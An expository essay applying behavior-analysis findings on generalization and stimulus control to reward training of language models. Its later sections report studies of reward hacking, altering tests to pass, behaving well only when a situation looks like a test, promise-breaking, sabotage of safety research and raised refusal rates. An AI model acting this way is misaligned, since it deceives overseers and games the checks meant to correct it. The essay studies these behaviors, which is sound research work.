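To test the method, Brown and Young added agents whose mazes also contained a distractor, an object that earned nothing, bringing the total to 298 agents. The distractor makes the task a discrimination, and in the simulation it lowers the value of features that would lead the agent to the wrong object. Using 57 numbers shared by all the agents, the method correctly predicted the preferred object in about 88% of the pairs that were not near-ties. A version that used only the last training stage was right in 77%. The method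 also predicted the preferences of agents with distractors when it had been fitted only to agents without them. The test was less informative about the order of the training stages, since a version that ignored order did almost as well, at 87%.

The maze agents support the idea that cue competition is a general feature of learning from reward and does not require an animal's brain. They are weaker evidence about language models. The preference for shape over color is a known tendency of the image-processing networks that Brown and Young used, and it does not show which cues are salient to a model that processes text. Their agents also started with random weights, whereas a language model has already learned from a large amount of text before its first reward. Finally, Brown and Young trained only one agent per history, so they could not see whether different cues would come to control two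 identically trained agents, as happened with Reynolds's pigeons.

The features were also known in advance. Every object had a color and a shape, and the method assumes that their values add up. A prompt has no predefined list of features. Its wording, length, topic, format and apparent author could all become cues, alone or in combination, and the developer may not think of the one that matters. Discrimination training can separate only the cues that someone has thought to separate, or that happen to vary independently in the data.

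Judging by its mechanism alone, discrimination training should carry over to language models, because it changes which responses earn reward in which situations and requires nothing peculiar to animals. Developers already do something like it when they train models on harmful requests together with harmless requests that resemble them. But no one seems to have run a controlled version of Jenkins and Harrison's comparison on language models. Two copies of a model would receive the same rewarded prompts, only one would also train on contrasting prompts, and the researcher would then present the cues separately to both. Until someone runs this experiment, discrimination training as a way to choose the controlling cue counts as untested in language models, though it has better support than most practices given that rating.

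## Training varied examples so that a behavior generalizes

Discrimination training requires a trainer to guess which incidental cue might come to control the behavior. Varying the training examples can weaken many such cues at once, including some the trainer didn't think of. If a child learns to greet several people in several rooms, no single face or piece of furniture accompanies every reward. Behavior analysts call each trained instance an exemplar, whether it is a person, a place, a task or a form of the response.

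### Train and hope

In *An Implicit Technology of Generalization* (1977), Trevor Stokes and Donald Baer reviewed about 270 studies that bore on generalization. Many researchers at the time thought of generalization as something that simply happens when a learner fails to tell two situations apart. Stokes and Baer argued that trainers should produce it deliberately, and they sorted what researchers had done so far into nine categories:

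- Train and hope: teach the behavior and see whether it spreads.
- Sequential modification: add training in each setting where it fails to appear.
- Natural maintaining contingencies: teach behavior that everyday life will reward.
- Sufficient exemplars: train more instances until untrained ones follow.
- Train loosely: vary the conditions of training and accept varied responses.
- Indiscriminable contingencies: make it hard to tell when reward is available.
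- Common stimuli: bring features of the target setting into training.
- Mediated generalization: teach something the learner can carry along, such as a verbal rule.
- Train "to generalize": reward generalizing itself.

Nearly half of the studies were cases of train and hope, and about 90% of those reported that the behavior generalized. This figure is weak evidence that the other eight categories are unnecessary, because failures can drop out of the count. Suppose that 200 teams train and hope, and that the behavior generalizes for 100 of them. Of the other 100 teams, 60 add training in the new settings, which turns their studies into cases of sequential modification, and 30 never publish. The remaining studies show 100 successes and 10 failures, a success rate of 91%, although the behavior generalized for only half of the teams. The count also excludes teams that never checked for generalization,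 and a study can report success when the behavior appeared in only some of the new situations.

Stokes and Baer advised trainers to act as if generalization never happens unless they plan for it. It sometimes does, as when Guttman and Kalish's pigeons pecked at colors they had never seen in training. The advice is still a sensible working rule, because unnecessary planning only takes some time, while a trainer who wrongly counts on generalization may not find out until the behavior fails somewhere important.

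Researchers have followed the advice only in part. *Generalization and Maintenance of Prosocial Skills* (Arredulfo, McKeown and Morrison, 2026) reviewed experiments that taught people skills such as sharing, helping and cooperating. Of 74 articles, 19 did not test whether the skill generalized or lasted. The true proportion is probably higher, because the search terms favored articles that mentioned generalization or maintenance. In the other 55, researchers tested for new forms of a skill less often than for the same skill in new situations, and they still often just hoped the skill would last.

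### Two trainers and three vending machines

Stokes, Baer and Jackson (1974) taught four institutionalized children with intellectual disabilities to greet people by waving. When only one trainer had taught a child, the child usually did not wave to the more than 20 other staff members who had taken no part in the training. After a second trainer also began to teach and reward the wave, three of the children greeted the other staff at high rates for one to six months.

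The Rescorla-Wagner rule, which divides a limited amount of strength among the cues present, suggests why a second trainer helps. Let the intended cue be a person approaching, with a salience of 0.1, and let each trainer's appearance be an incidental cue with a salience of 0.3. When several trainers take turns, the approach gains strength on every trial, but a trainer's appearance gains only when that trainer is there. Call the final strength of the approach $a$, that of each trainer's appearance $t$ and the number of trainers $n$. Each trial adds a third as much to the approach as to the appearance of the trainer present, so $a = nt/3$. Learning stops when $a + t = 1$, which gives

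$$a = \frac{n}{n+3}.$$

| Number of trainers | Approach | Each trainer's appearance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 9 | 0.75 | 0.25 |

The approach is the only thing that training has in common with meeting a staff member the child has never trained with, so the middle column indicates how much transfers. The children seem to have improved more than the step from 0.25 to 0.40 would suggest. Perhaps they wave only once a cue is strong enough, or the second trainer led them to pay less attention to faces.

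Training more examples of one type of behavior does not always make it transfer to other types. Garcia, Baer and Firestone (1971) studied generalized imitation, in which a child who has earned rewards for copying some actions also copies new ones that earn nothing. They taught four children with intellectual disabilities to imitate small movements, large movements and short vocal sounds, one type after another, and kept testing untrained actions of each type. The children copied new actions of the types they had already trained on, but not of the types they hadn't. A response class is a set of responses that become more frequent together when only some of them earn reward. Copying a new hand movement belonged to the same class as copying a trained one, but copying a sound did not until the training included sounds.

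The range of the examples matters as well as their number, and Sprague and Horner (1984) separated the two effects. They taught six high school students with moderate or severe intellectual disabilities to use vending machines, then tested them on ten machines not used in training. Training used one machine, three similar machines, or three machines chosen to cover the ways the machines in the area differed. Only the varied set led to a large improvement on the untrained machines, and training on three similar machines was little better than training on one.

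In general case programming, the trainer first defines the full range of situations where the learner will need the behavior, then works out how those situations differ and which differences call for a different response. For vending machines, these differences include where the coins go in and whether the customer pushes a button or pulls a lever. The trainer picks the smallest set of examples that covers these differences, adds cases where the behavior would be wrong, and tests the learner on examples left out of the training. This takes a lot of work before training starts, but it can save training time because behavior trained on three well-chosen machines may generalize better than behavior trained on a dozen similar ones.

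Kimberly Kirby and Warren Bickel (1988) argued that stimulus control explains most of the methods on Stokes and Baer's list. In their view, a behavior appears in a new situation when the cues that control it are present there, so a trainer who wants generalization should make sure that the relevant cues gain control and the irrelevant ones do not. This also explains when variety fails. If all the trainers in the greeting example wear the same white coat, and the coat is as noticeable as the approach, the two cues gain equal strength because both are present on every trial. Adding trainers then weakens the control by faces but strengthens the control by the coat. The coat and the approach each end up at 0.20 with one trainer and 0.43 with nine.

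The order of the exemplars can matter too. Schroeder and Baer (1972) taught children with intellectual disabilities to imitate vocal sounds, either one at a time until the child mastered each, or several during the same period. The children learned the trained sounds either way, but they imitated untrained sounds better after concurrent training. The Rescorla-Wagner rule doesn't account for this. With two trainers, it gives the approach a strength of 0.44 if the second starts after the first has finished, slightly more than the 0.40 it gives if they alternate. The advantage of concurrent training may come from attention, which the rule leaves out, since a learner who meets several exemplars together can more easily notice what they share.

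Within a stage, reward-based fine-tuning usually trains varied examples concurrently, because each update draws on a mixture of prompts. But developers often run several stages in sequence. The preferences of Brown and Young's maze agents depended on the order of training when the objects shared a feature, which is a reason to check whether the order of stages matters.

### Loose training and rewards for novelty

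General case programming requires the trainer to know which differences matter. Loose training is an easier substitute when the trainer doesn't know. The trainer keeps few conditions fixed and accepts a range of correct responses. In later practical advice, Baer suggested that teachers change their tone of voice, wording, clothes and position, and teach in noisy and quiet rooms and at different times of day, all as unpredictably as possible. Few of these changes matter individually, but together they keep the behavior from coming to depend on any one irrelevant detail of the training.

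For a model, loose training means varying the length, format, tone and apparent author of the prompts, and accepting any sensible clarifying question rather than one set phrase. If the variation is random, it may miss the differences that matter in deployment, a problem Baer's teachers also face. For example, a thousand prompts could vary in format and tone but all ask for travel bookings.

A trainer can also reward generalization directly. Elizabeth Goetz and Donald Baer (1973) praised preschool children for each block construction that differed from those they had already built that day. The children built a wider variety of forms, including some they had never built before. When Goetz and Baer praised repeated forms instead, the variety fell. Karen Pryor, Richard Haag and Joseph O'Reilly (1969) rewarded a porpoise with fish only for movements they had not rewarded before, and it eventually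 began to produce one new movement after another. A trainer can therefore reward novelty itself, even though no two of the rewarded responses are the same.

In practice, this method is hard to tell apart from loose training. Arredulfo and colleagues had to revise their definitions of both categories because coders often disagreed about whether a study trained "to generalize". The coders disagreed because many trainers reward a new form of a skill as they would any correct response, with no extra reward for novelty.

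GRPO does something faintly similar, though no one planned it. It updates the model more strongly on rare successes, which favors spreading a behavior to prompts where it is still uncommon, but only prompts in the training set. A developer could go further and give extra reward when a wanted behavior appears in an unfamiliar kind of task, but a bonus for novelty alone would also reward strange responses. Training models "to generalize" is untested as a way of spreading traits such as honesty.

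### Varied solutions and later learning

The experiment on models that most resembles Sprague and Horner's concerns reasoning skill. Before reward training, developers commonly train a model to imitate worked solutions. *Selecting Diverse SFT Traces Improves Post-RL Generalization* (Zhang, Wu and Li, 2026) compared two equal-sized sets of correct solutions from the same pool. The solutions in one set differed as much as possible in their sequences of steps, while those in the other resembled each other. Zhang, Wu and Li trained a copy of the model on each set, then gave both copies the same reward training.

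The copy trained on varied solutions did better. With OLMo3-7B, it solved 16.9 percentage points more of the test puzzles whose types appeared in both copies' reward training but not in the worked solutions, given eight attempts at each. Across all the test puzzles, it alone solved 1,133, and the other copy alone solved 53. It also did better on puzzles harder than any in training.

In a separate comparison, Zhang and colleagues varied how many other models had written the solutions. Using twelve of these "teachers" instead of one, with the same number of solutions, raised scores on held-out puzzles by about 18 points. Increasing the types of puzzle from 16 to 399 added at most 6.4 points, and less than half a point when there were twelve teachers. Here too, how the examples differed mattered more than how many kinds of task they covered.

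The twelve teachers probably help for a different reason than the two trainers in the greeting study. Varying the trainers helps the child learn to ignore the trainer's face, while varying the teacher models shows the model several ways to attack a problem, which makes it more likely to find one that works. Zhang and colleagues looked for this effect by sampling eight answers to each of 64 problems before reward training began. The copy trained on varied solutions gave a mixture of right and wrong answers on 35 problems, and the other copy did so on 30. GRPO can learn only from mixed groups, so the difference is in the expected direction, but it is small. The main comparison, which used OLMo3-7B, also rests on single training runs, although the advantage appeared with several other models and sets of problems.

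### Rewarding beneficial traits

A skill such as solving puzzles may generalize differently from a trait such as honesty. In June 2026, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues described OpenAI experiments on such traits in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*. They chose fifteen traits, including truthfulness, fairness, openness to correction and caution about risks, and twelve domains, including health, law, education and engineering. A language model wrote conversations that each combined a trait with a domain, along with criteria for grading the response. In one conversation, a director wants the status lights on 620 warehouse robots to look brighter before an important visit in 50 minutes. A good response avoids updating the whole fleet's software just for appearances.

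The researchers made the situations hard enough that neither ordinary helpfulness nor a flat refusal would score well. They then replaced 5% of the data in a standard reward-training run with these conversations and compared the resulting model with one trained for the same amount on standard data alone. On new conversations of the same kind, the trait-trained model scored 0.61 and the baseline scored 0.41.

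They also ran 53 evaluations built independently of the training data, which covered deception, cheating on tasks, safety, health advice and other matters. The trait-trained model did better on 44 of them, and the average gain over all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. Thirty of the improvements were statistically significant, and so were three declines. Further runs changed the 5% in different ways:

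| What the 5% contained | What earned reward in it | Compared with the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| All twelve domains | Beneficial traits | Better on 44 of 53 evaluations, average gain 9.1 points |
| No health or science | Beneficial traits | Better on health and mental health evaluations |
| Health only | Beneficial behavior | Better on 17 of 19 evaluations, average gain 11.3 points |
| All twelve domains | General helpfulness and following instructions | No significant improvement on any of 10 evaluations |

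The last row is important because it holds the situations constant and changes the contingency. The model did not measurably benefit from seeing hard ethical situations unless good behavior in them earned the reward. The run that rewarded beneficial traits improved significantly on 7 of the same 10 evaluations.

The reported error bars reflect variation between test questions, not between repeated training runs, so part of the difference between any two models could be luck. The trait-trained model even gained 7.1 points on a software engineering benchmark, which the conversations were not designed to improve. This comparison makes an unlucky baseline run a less likely explanation, because the model trained for general helpfulness should then have beaten the baseline too.

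Some of the generalization went too far. The trait-trained model refused 2.7% of requests in everyday conversations, compared with 1.5% for the baseline. It also refused more on the alignment evaluations, where refusing is more often right (23.9%, compared with 13.2%). But refusals don't explain most of the gains. When Jagadeesh and colleagues looked only at questions that both models answered, the trait-trained model still did better on 19 of 20 evaluations.

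The gains were smaller on the 16 of 53 evaluations that drew on data from OpenAI's actual users. They averaged 3.6 points, which implies an average of about 11.5 points on the other 37. This gap doesn't prove that the model behaves better when a situation looks like a test, because the two groups measured different things. Still, 3.6 points is probably a better guide to what users would notice.

Other researchers have reproduced the effect in one model. Samyani and Jozdien (2026) did not have OpenAI's data, so for *Beneficial Trait RL* they built their own and ran 100 steps of GRPO on the open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B. The traits generalized to domains left out of training and to alignment benchmarks. The results were much weaker in the other models they tried. They suspect that their data was not good enough to improve those models, or that newer models had less room to improve. If either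 is right, the method may depend heavily on the quality of the exemplars or on the starting model.

### Why one domain can be enough

Given the greeting study, the health-only run is the most surprising of the four. Its new exemplars all came from one domain, yet the model changed in unrelated domains. The model's score for not cheating on impossible coding tasks rose from 0.14 to 0.40, and its score for avoiding deception in its written reasoning rose from 0.60 to 0.66. Its score on a broad measure of misalignment also improved, but that change could easily be due to chance.

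Work on harmful behavior had already shown transfer of this kind. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o to imitate 6,000 examples of responses that contained insecure code without telling the user about the flaws. The model then gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time to a selection of open questions unrelated to code, such as saying that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave no such answers. When the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as a computer security class, training on the same code did not produce the broad misalignment.

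That comparison shows that the model did not generalize from the form of the response. In Garcia, Baer and Firestone's study, actions that looked or sounded alike changed together. But in GPT-4o, writing flawed code for an unsuspecting user changed together with giving malicious advice, which looks nothing like it but also harms the person asking. Betley and colleagues also found that training on fewer distinct examples for the same number of steps produced less misalignment, so more distinct examples apparently widened the transfer, even though all of them were code.

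Their training used imitation rather than reward, but reward can have a similar effect. Jagadeesh and colleagues cite MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), whose models learned to exploit flaws in their graders during reward training. At about the same point, the models began to misbehave in other ways, and some tried to sabotage safety research.

This probably happens because pretraining has already given the model many of its response classes. A model that has read about many honest and dishonest characters can come to treat honesty about a medical source and honesty about a failed software test as parts of one way of behaving, so training on one part strengthens the rest. Jagadeesh and colleagues favor a similar account, in which training selects among personas, or characters, that the model learned to imitate in pretraining.

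Some evidence suggests that behavior transfers through features a network shares across tasks. In *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) trained copies of the same models on the same data, either with reward or by imitation. Reward training raised a small Qwen model's score on a test of common sense from 20% to about 50%, while imitation left it unchanged. A larger model started at 78% and did not improve with reward. Shi and colleagues then identified a small set of features, or recurring patterns of activity in the network, that were more active on problems that only the reward-trained copy solved. Disabling these features made the reward-trained models generalize worse, and amplifying them improved the original models, even on unseen tasks. The experiments tested problem solving, so they support the general idea of transfer through shared features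 but don't show that honesty works the same way.

The classes are probably looser than the word "persona" suggests. Jagadeesh and colleagues compared many OpenAI models on a large set of alignment evaluations and found that a model's rank on one evaluation correlated only weakly with its rank on another (0.11 on average). One underlying factor explained 28% of the variation between evaluations, compared with the 15% to 21% expected by chance. Alignment therefore looks more like several overlapping classes than a single one. Jagadeesh and colleagues also acknowledge that an evaluation can look quite different from the training data and still call for the same trait. In that case, the model is doing what the children did when they copied new hand movements, and the result is not evidence of transfer to a different class of behavior.

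### When pursuit of reward is the common feature

In every example used in reward training, a response earns reward if the grader scores it highly, whether or not the developer meant the examples to share this feature. A model could therefore do well on all the tasks by working out what the grader scores highly and producing it, which researchers call reward-seeking. Because this strategy works on every example, varying the examples would not weaken it and might strengthen it.

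*Physics of RL* explores this possibility with a toy model. On each task, the AI reasons about its reward with probability $p$ and earns $s$ on average when it does. Otherwise it relies on habits specific to the task and earns $l$. Its expected reward is

$$R = p\,s + (1-p)\,l.$$

As long as $s$ is greater than $l$, training makes reasoning about reward more common. But training also improves the task-specific habits, which raises $l$, and once $l$ catches up with $s$, training no longer favors reasoning about reward. Whether reward-seeking takes over depends on whether it spreads faster than the habits improve.

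For a fixed number of updates, adding more tasks slows the learning of task-specific habits but not of strategies that carry over fully from task to task. Suppose a developer can run 10,000 updates. Each set of task-specific habits gets 1,000 updates if there are ten tasks, but only ten if there are 1,000 tasks. A strategy that carries over fully is trained by all 10,000 in both cases. In the toy model, reward-seeking can therefore become dominant even if it is very rare at the start, provided there are enough different tasks. A plot of the number of tasks required against the starting probability is roughly a straight line on logarithmic scales.

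Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a more general framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, which measures the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. The paper tests the framework on training runs. The framework likewise predicts that, for a fixed amount of compute, more varied training favors strategies that work across environments, including reward-seeking.

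These arguments do not show that variety favors reward-seeking over good general traits. If truthfulness earns reward in every domain, all 10,000 updates strengthen it too. The toy model compares reward-seeking only with habits that hardly transfer, and it assumes that reasoning about reward gives the AI an initial advantage. If the toy model included a truthful strategy that transferred as well and earned as much reward, variety would no longer decide between the two. The outcome would depend more on their starting probabilities and on the cases where their scores differ. Measurements so far are mixed. Apollo Research and OpenAI found that one model increasingly sided with its grader during reward training, but *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) found no such effect in the open model Olmo 3.

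Discrimination training does little against reward-seeking, unlike an ordinary incidental cue, because a trainer can present the white coat without a reward but cannot reward a model for failing to earn reward. Wherever the grader makes a mistake, a model that correctly predicts the mistake outscores an honest one. The developer can improve the grader so that honest work scores at least as well, and can include tasks where a model that guesses what the grader wants tends to guess wrong. Blocking might also help if the developer establishes the intended trait first, but nobody seems to have tested it against reward-seeking in a language model.

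### Choosing what to vary

Training on varied examples also helps language models generalize problem-solving skills. Zhang and colleagues found that it had an advantage at equal budgets. The evidence is less direct for traits such as honesty. Jagadeesh and colleagues showed that rewarded traits generalize, but they did not report a comparison of one domain with twelve on the same evaluations, so it is unclear how much the variety of domains added. General case programming, which includes a deliberate survey of how situations differ, is untested for traits.

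A developer who wanted to run that test could start with a model that has learned to ask clarifying questions only about travel bookings. A good set of training examples would vary everything the behavior should not depend on. The ambiguous requests would cover law, medicine and programming, and would come in long and short messages, from polite and impatient users, early and late in a conversation. These features should vary independently, because if all the legal requests are long, the examples don't separate subject from length. A few dozen well-chosen combinations may work better than thousands of near copies, though models differ enough from Sprague and Horner's students that the developer should check.

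Training examples should vary the form of the response where the situation calls for it. Sometimes the best response to an ambiguous request is to ask a question, and sometimes it is to state an assumption and carry on. A model trained only on examples that ask questions may ask one even when it should state an assumption, like the students who pushed on a machine that had a lever.

The reason for the reward must be the same across all the examples. If a clarifying question earns reward because the missing information would change the answer, graders in every domain should apply that criterion. If graders reward caution in legal requests but speed in programming requests, the examples share no rule for the model to learn. As in any discrimination training, the set also needs contrasting cases, which here are clear requests that vary in the same ways as the ambiguous ones.

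Finally, the developer should keep some domains and combinations out of training and test on those. The presence of grading will still be hard to vary, because someone or something has to grade every example that can earn a reward.

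## Behavior that appears only where it is trained or graded

A model is rewarded only when it is graded, so signs of grading can become the cue for its good behavior. Behavior analysts saw a similar problem in clinics, where a child would use a new skill with the therapist in the treatment room and nowhere else.

### Adults and rooms as cues

Redd and Birnbrauer (1969), in *Adults as discriminative stimuli for different reinforcement contingencies with retarded children*, showed how a person becomes a cue. Two adults took turns joining a group of children with intellectual disabilities. One gave food and praise for cooperative play, and the other gave rewards at fixed intervals, whatever the children were doing. The researchers followed two of the children closely. Both started playing when the first adult came in, while the second adult's arrival made no difference.

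The adults also differed in sex, status and how well the children knew them, and any of these could have explained the result. So the researchers stopped the rewards until the effect faded, then had the adults swap roles. The children now played when the other adult came in. In *Effects of mixed reinforcement contingencies on adults' control of children's behavior*, Redd (1969) again found, with two boys in separate play groups, that the adult who rewarded specific behavior gained control over it.

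In one sense, these children learned correctly, because playing together earned food only when a certain adult was there. The result is a failure only if the trainer wanted them to play together at other times too.

Arnold Rincover and Robert Koegel (1975) studied cues unrelated to whether a reward was available. They taught ten autistic children to follow a simple instruction in a treatment room. An unfamiliar adult then took each child outdoors and gave the same instruction. Four did not respond. For these four, the researchers introduced features of the treatment room outdoors one at a time, then removed each one to see whether the child stopped responding. Each child had been responding to something incidental, such as a movement of the therapist's hand or the table and chairs. These children had not learned to follow the instruction at all, so more practice in the treatment room would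 probably not have helped.

The same procedure would work well on a language model. A developer could take a request from ordinary use on which the trained behavior fails, then add features of the training prompts, such as their layout or opening instructions, until the behavior returns. This would be easier than with children, who keep learning during the tests, because a model with fixed weights retains nothing from one version of the request to the next.

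### Making training resemble the place of use

If a behavior depends on cues that are missing where people need it, a trainer can make that setting and the training setting more alike. Stokes and Baer called this programming common stimuli. It is one of the two strategies Arredulfo and colleagues found most often in research on skills such as sharing and helping. Trainers usually include something in the teaching from the setting where the behavior is needed, such as a child's classmates, the materials the child will work with or the location itself.

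A trainer can also bring a cue from the training setting into the new one. In a 1976 study, Stokes and Baer had pairs of preschool children teach each other to recognize words. A child tested alone elsewhere did not reliably read the new words, but did better when the partner was there too. A classmate is a convenient cue because classmates are present in many places where children read. The table and chairs in Rincover and Koegel's study also brought back the response, but furniture is impractical to move from place to place.

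Training with features of the setting where the behavior will be used teaches the learner to respond to new cues found there. But bringing a cue from training into that setting leaves the behavior as dependent on that cue as before, so the behavior may fail again wherever the cue is missing.

### Hiding when reward applies

The other remedy, indiscriminable contingencies, keeps the learner from telling when a behavior will earn reward. Schwarz and Hawkins (1970) tried it with a sixth-grade student. They filmed the student in mathematics and spelling lessons, then showed the student the mathematics film after school and gave rewards for good posture, not touching the face and speaking loudly enough in it. The student's behavior also improved in spelling, although behavior in that lesson did not affect the rewards.

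Fowler and Baer (1981), in *DO I HAVE TO BE GOOD ALL DAY?*, tested whether the delay was responsible. Seven preschool children earned rewards for their behavior in one classroom setting but not in another later that day. When the reward came right after the first setting, their behavior improved only there, except that two children who had started with the late reward kept behaving well in both settings. When the same reward came at the end of the day, behavior improved in both. *Reinforcement Delay and Across-Setting Generalization in an Intermediate School Special Class* describes a similar comparison with eight children aged 11 to 13. They spent less time off task in the rewarded lesson with either timing, but the improvement spread to another lesson only when the reward came late.

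These three studies included 16 children in total, and they don't show why the late reward worked. The children may have been unsure which lesson earned the reward. But a reward at the end of the day also follows good behavior in the unrewarded setting, and might strengthen that behavior directly.

*An Investigation into the Efficacy of Self-Monitoring* (Hinderliter, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) describes a clearer example of a learner who keeps track of the rule for earning rewards. Curtis, a participant in earlier research, recorded his own repetitive movements or phrases. When he was rewarded for accurate records, he recorded accurately but continued the behavior. He reduced it only when he was rewarded for doing so.

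Hinderliter and colleagues worked with three boys. Two reduced such behavior after learning to record it, but the third did so only when the reward depended on reducing it. The researchers then switched between rewarding him for accurate recording and rewarding him for the absence of the behavior, without telling him which rule applied. The behavior stayed low, which is promising, though the result comes from only one boy. His best strategy was to satisfy both rules, and he apparently did.

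Using indiscriminable contingencies is nevertheless standard advice. Binghamton University's *Promoting Generalization*, a handout for practitioners, recommends delaying rewards once a child has mastered a skill and giving them only some of the time. Separately, rewarding a behavior intermittently can make it last longer after the rewards stop.

### Models that recognize a test

Language models can often tell when a situation looks like a test. In March 2026, OpenAI published *Metagaming Matters for Training, Evaluation, and Oversight*, in which Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya trace this tendency through part of the reward training of OpenAI's o3 model. They examined checkpoints, copies of the model saved during training, from a period when training aimed only at improving capabilities and had not yet included safety training. On alignment tests, the share of responses in which the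 model's written reasoning mentioned an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although the training itself contained no such tests. The share stayed at zero on capability tests, so the model was not just calling everything an alignment test.

Schoen and Nitishinskaya use "metagaming" for a broader habit of reasoning about how a situation is graded or overseen when the situation itself does not prompt it. Metagaming became more common in both kinds of test. The increase also occurred in a test where the length of the model's reasoning hardly changed, so longer reasoning does not explain it.

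Metagaming does not always change what a model does. In one test, the model reasoned more about oversight over time, but it misbehaved about as often at the end as at the start. A model can also correctly recognize a test but guess wrong about which answer will score well. For example, it may conclude that the grader rewards obedience when the test is meant to check whether it refuses a harmful request.

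Safety training reduced metagaming in some tests and not in others. On an impossible coding task, the share of responses with metagaming was 62.1% before safety training and 58.3% in the released model. In a test that tempts the model to falsify records, that share fell from 54.9% to 2.7%, and misbehavior fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. OpenAI could not yet say whether the model in the second test had come to behave well for better reasons or had merely stopped writing down its thoughts about grading.

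In ordinary use, explicit metagaming is rare. Reviewers confirmed it in about 0.03% of the model's turns in a sample of ChatGPT conversations, and the model showed no awareness of being deployed in any of the confirmed cases. These figures cover only what the model wrote, so they are a lower bound on how often it was sensitive to signs of grading.

Reward can also directly teach a model to act differently in tests. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* (ICML 2026) describes four training environments that each contained a loophole. Models learned to appear safe only in test-like situations, to claim too readily that their answers were correct, to copy text that raised an automatic score, and to alter a score they had access to. They often found these strategies without being told to look for them. In some cases, their ordinary performance held steady or improved, so a developer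 who watched only the usual scores would not have noticed the problem.

The strategies carried over to other situations in limited ways. In several cases, strategies learned from reward were harder to remove than those learned by imitation. The environment that encouraged safe behavior only in test-like situations resembles Redd and Birnbrauer's experiment, with the test in place of the adult. It shows that models can learn this discrimination when the reward favors it. Because the researchers built the loopholes on purpose, the results do not show how often ordinary training favors it.

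### Changing what a model believes about its grader

A model that does what its developer wants behaves identically to one that does what its grader rewards, as long as the developer and the grader agree. To tell the two models apart, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, made the developer and the grader disagree. They changed what models believed about the grader and measured how much the models' behavior changed. They define reward-seeking as this sensitivity to beliefs about the grader, and a "belief" here is information that the model has absorbed and acts on.

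The researchers had a language model write about 4,600 documents for each belief they wanted to instill, including news articles, internal memos and academic papers, all set in a world where the belief was true. They then trained the model under study to predict the text of these documents, as in pretraining. They didn't simply state the grader's preference in the prompt because a capable model may doubt an odd claim there, or take it for a test and respond accordingly. The documents described what the grader and other parties preferred but never showed an AI acting on those preferences, so the model had no behavior to imitate.

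Giving the model one belief at a time was not enough, because the model could infer other beliefs from it. In early experiments, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law favored a certain style of code. It concluded that the leadership would want to comply with the law, and it adopted the style. Similarly, a model that learns what the grader likes may assume that users like it too. The researchers therefore gave one copy of the model two opposed beliefs at once, and gave a second copy the same beliefs with the roles reversed.

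Let $f$ be a feature of the code, such as a list comprehension, which is a compact way to build a list in the programming language Python. Let $\neg f$ be the alternative, here an ordinary loop, $G$ the grader and $D$ another party, such as the user. The measure is

$$\text{gap} = R(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - R(G_{\neg f}, D_f).$$

The first term is how often comprehensions appear in code from the copy that believes the grader wants them and the user wants loops. The second term is the same rate for the copy with the reverse beliefs. If the rates are 70% and 30%, the gap is 40 percentage points in the grader's favor. A model that follows the user has a negative gap. If the documents just make comprehensions more likely, whoever is said to want them, both rates rise by about the same amount and the gap stays near zero.

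Højmark and colleagues first checked the method on three models they had trained, one to please the user, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming problems, the method correctly identified whom each model was trained to please. On three other tests, the user-pleasing model slightly favored the grader, perhaps because the original model already did and the training had not fully overcome that tendency.

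They then applied the method to four checkpoints from o3's capabilities training. They retrained 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for each combination of three matters of coding style, six pairings of four parties (the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law) and the two directions of each pairing. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the gap in the grader's favor over each of the other three parties trended upward during training, while the gaps among those three changed comparatively little. The late checkpoints had therefore become more sensitive to the grader in particular, rather than to instructions from anyone with authority. The increase was clear on two of the four main tests and mixed on the other two.

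Coding style is harmless, so the researchers also tested honesty. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool that it needed to finish the work. One copy of each checkpoint had learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other had learned the reverse. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise.

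| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Gap | Ratio of the odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points | 2 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points | 68 |

The last column compares the odds of breaking the promise, such as 87 to 13 against 9 to 91 for the late checkpoint. For coding style, the researchers reported the logarithm of this ratio, because a rate already close to 0% or 100% can get only slightly closer. The pattern also appeared in a second task, where the model was under pressure to submit false reports.

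Before learning either belief about the grader, the late checkpoint broke its promise almost as often as the copy that learned that the grader rewarded finishing. Most of the gap between the two copies therefore comes from the other one, which became far more honest after learning that the grader rewarded honesty. The original checkpoint may already have been acting as though only finishing counted. The 9% is evidence that the model can keep a promise, but its honesty depended heavily on what it thought would score well.

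The gap in the grader's favor was also wider in a model that had learned to exploit its rewards. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b on programming tasks until it learned to pass by altering the tests of its code. The average gap for comprehensions was 33 percentage points in the original model and 86 in the trained one. The documents did not mention the trick it had learned, so the training had apparently made it more responsive to graders in general. In a second model, Kimi K2.5, the gap grew from 2 to 15 points after similar training. Redwood Research had independently judged that this model adopted the exploit less strongly.

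These experiments cover one training run of one model family, plus the two models from Redwood Research, and mostly use short programming tasks. The o3 checkpoints had not gone through safety training, so the figures do not describe the model that OpenAI released. The researchers also had to revise their documents many times before the method worked reliably, so a small gap in another model could reflect poor documents rather than a lack of reward-seeking.

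### Is reward the model's goal?

In the 2022 LessWrong post *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target*, Alex Turner argued that people are wrong to describe reward training as producing agents that want reward. His account of how training works fits the update rule, which only strengthens whatever in the network produced a high-scoring response. A model that solved a problem by careful arithmetic becomes more inclined to do careful arithmetic, whether or not it cares about the score.

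The point applies even more clearly to language models than to animals. A pigeon sees and tastes the grain, so it can come to look for grain. A language model usually doesn't observe its reward, because the algorithm applies the score after the response is complete. To pursue reward, the model has to infer from the text it is given that its response will be graded and what will score well. Pretrained models can do this because they were trained on a lot of text about tests, graders and AI training.

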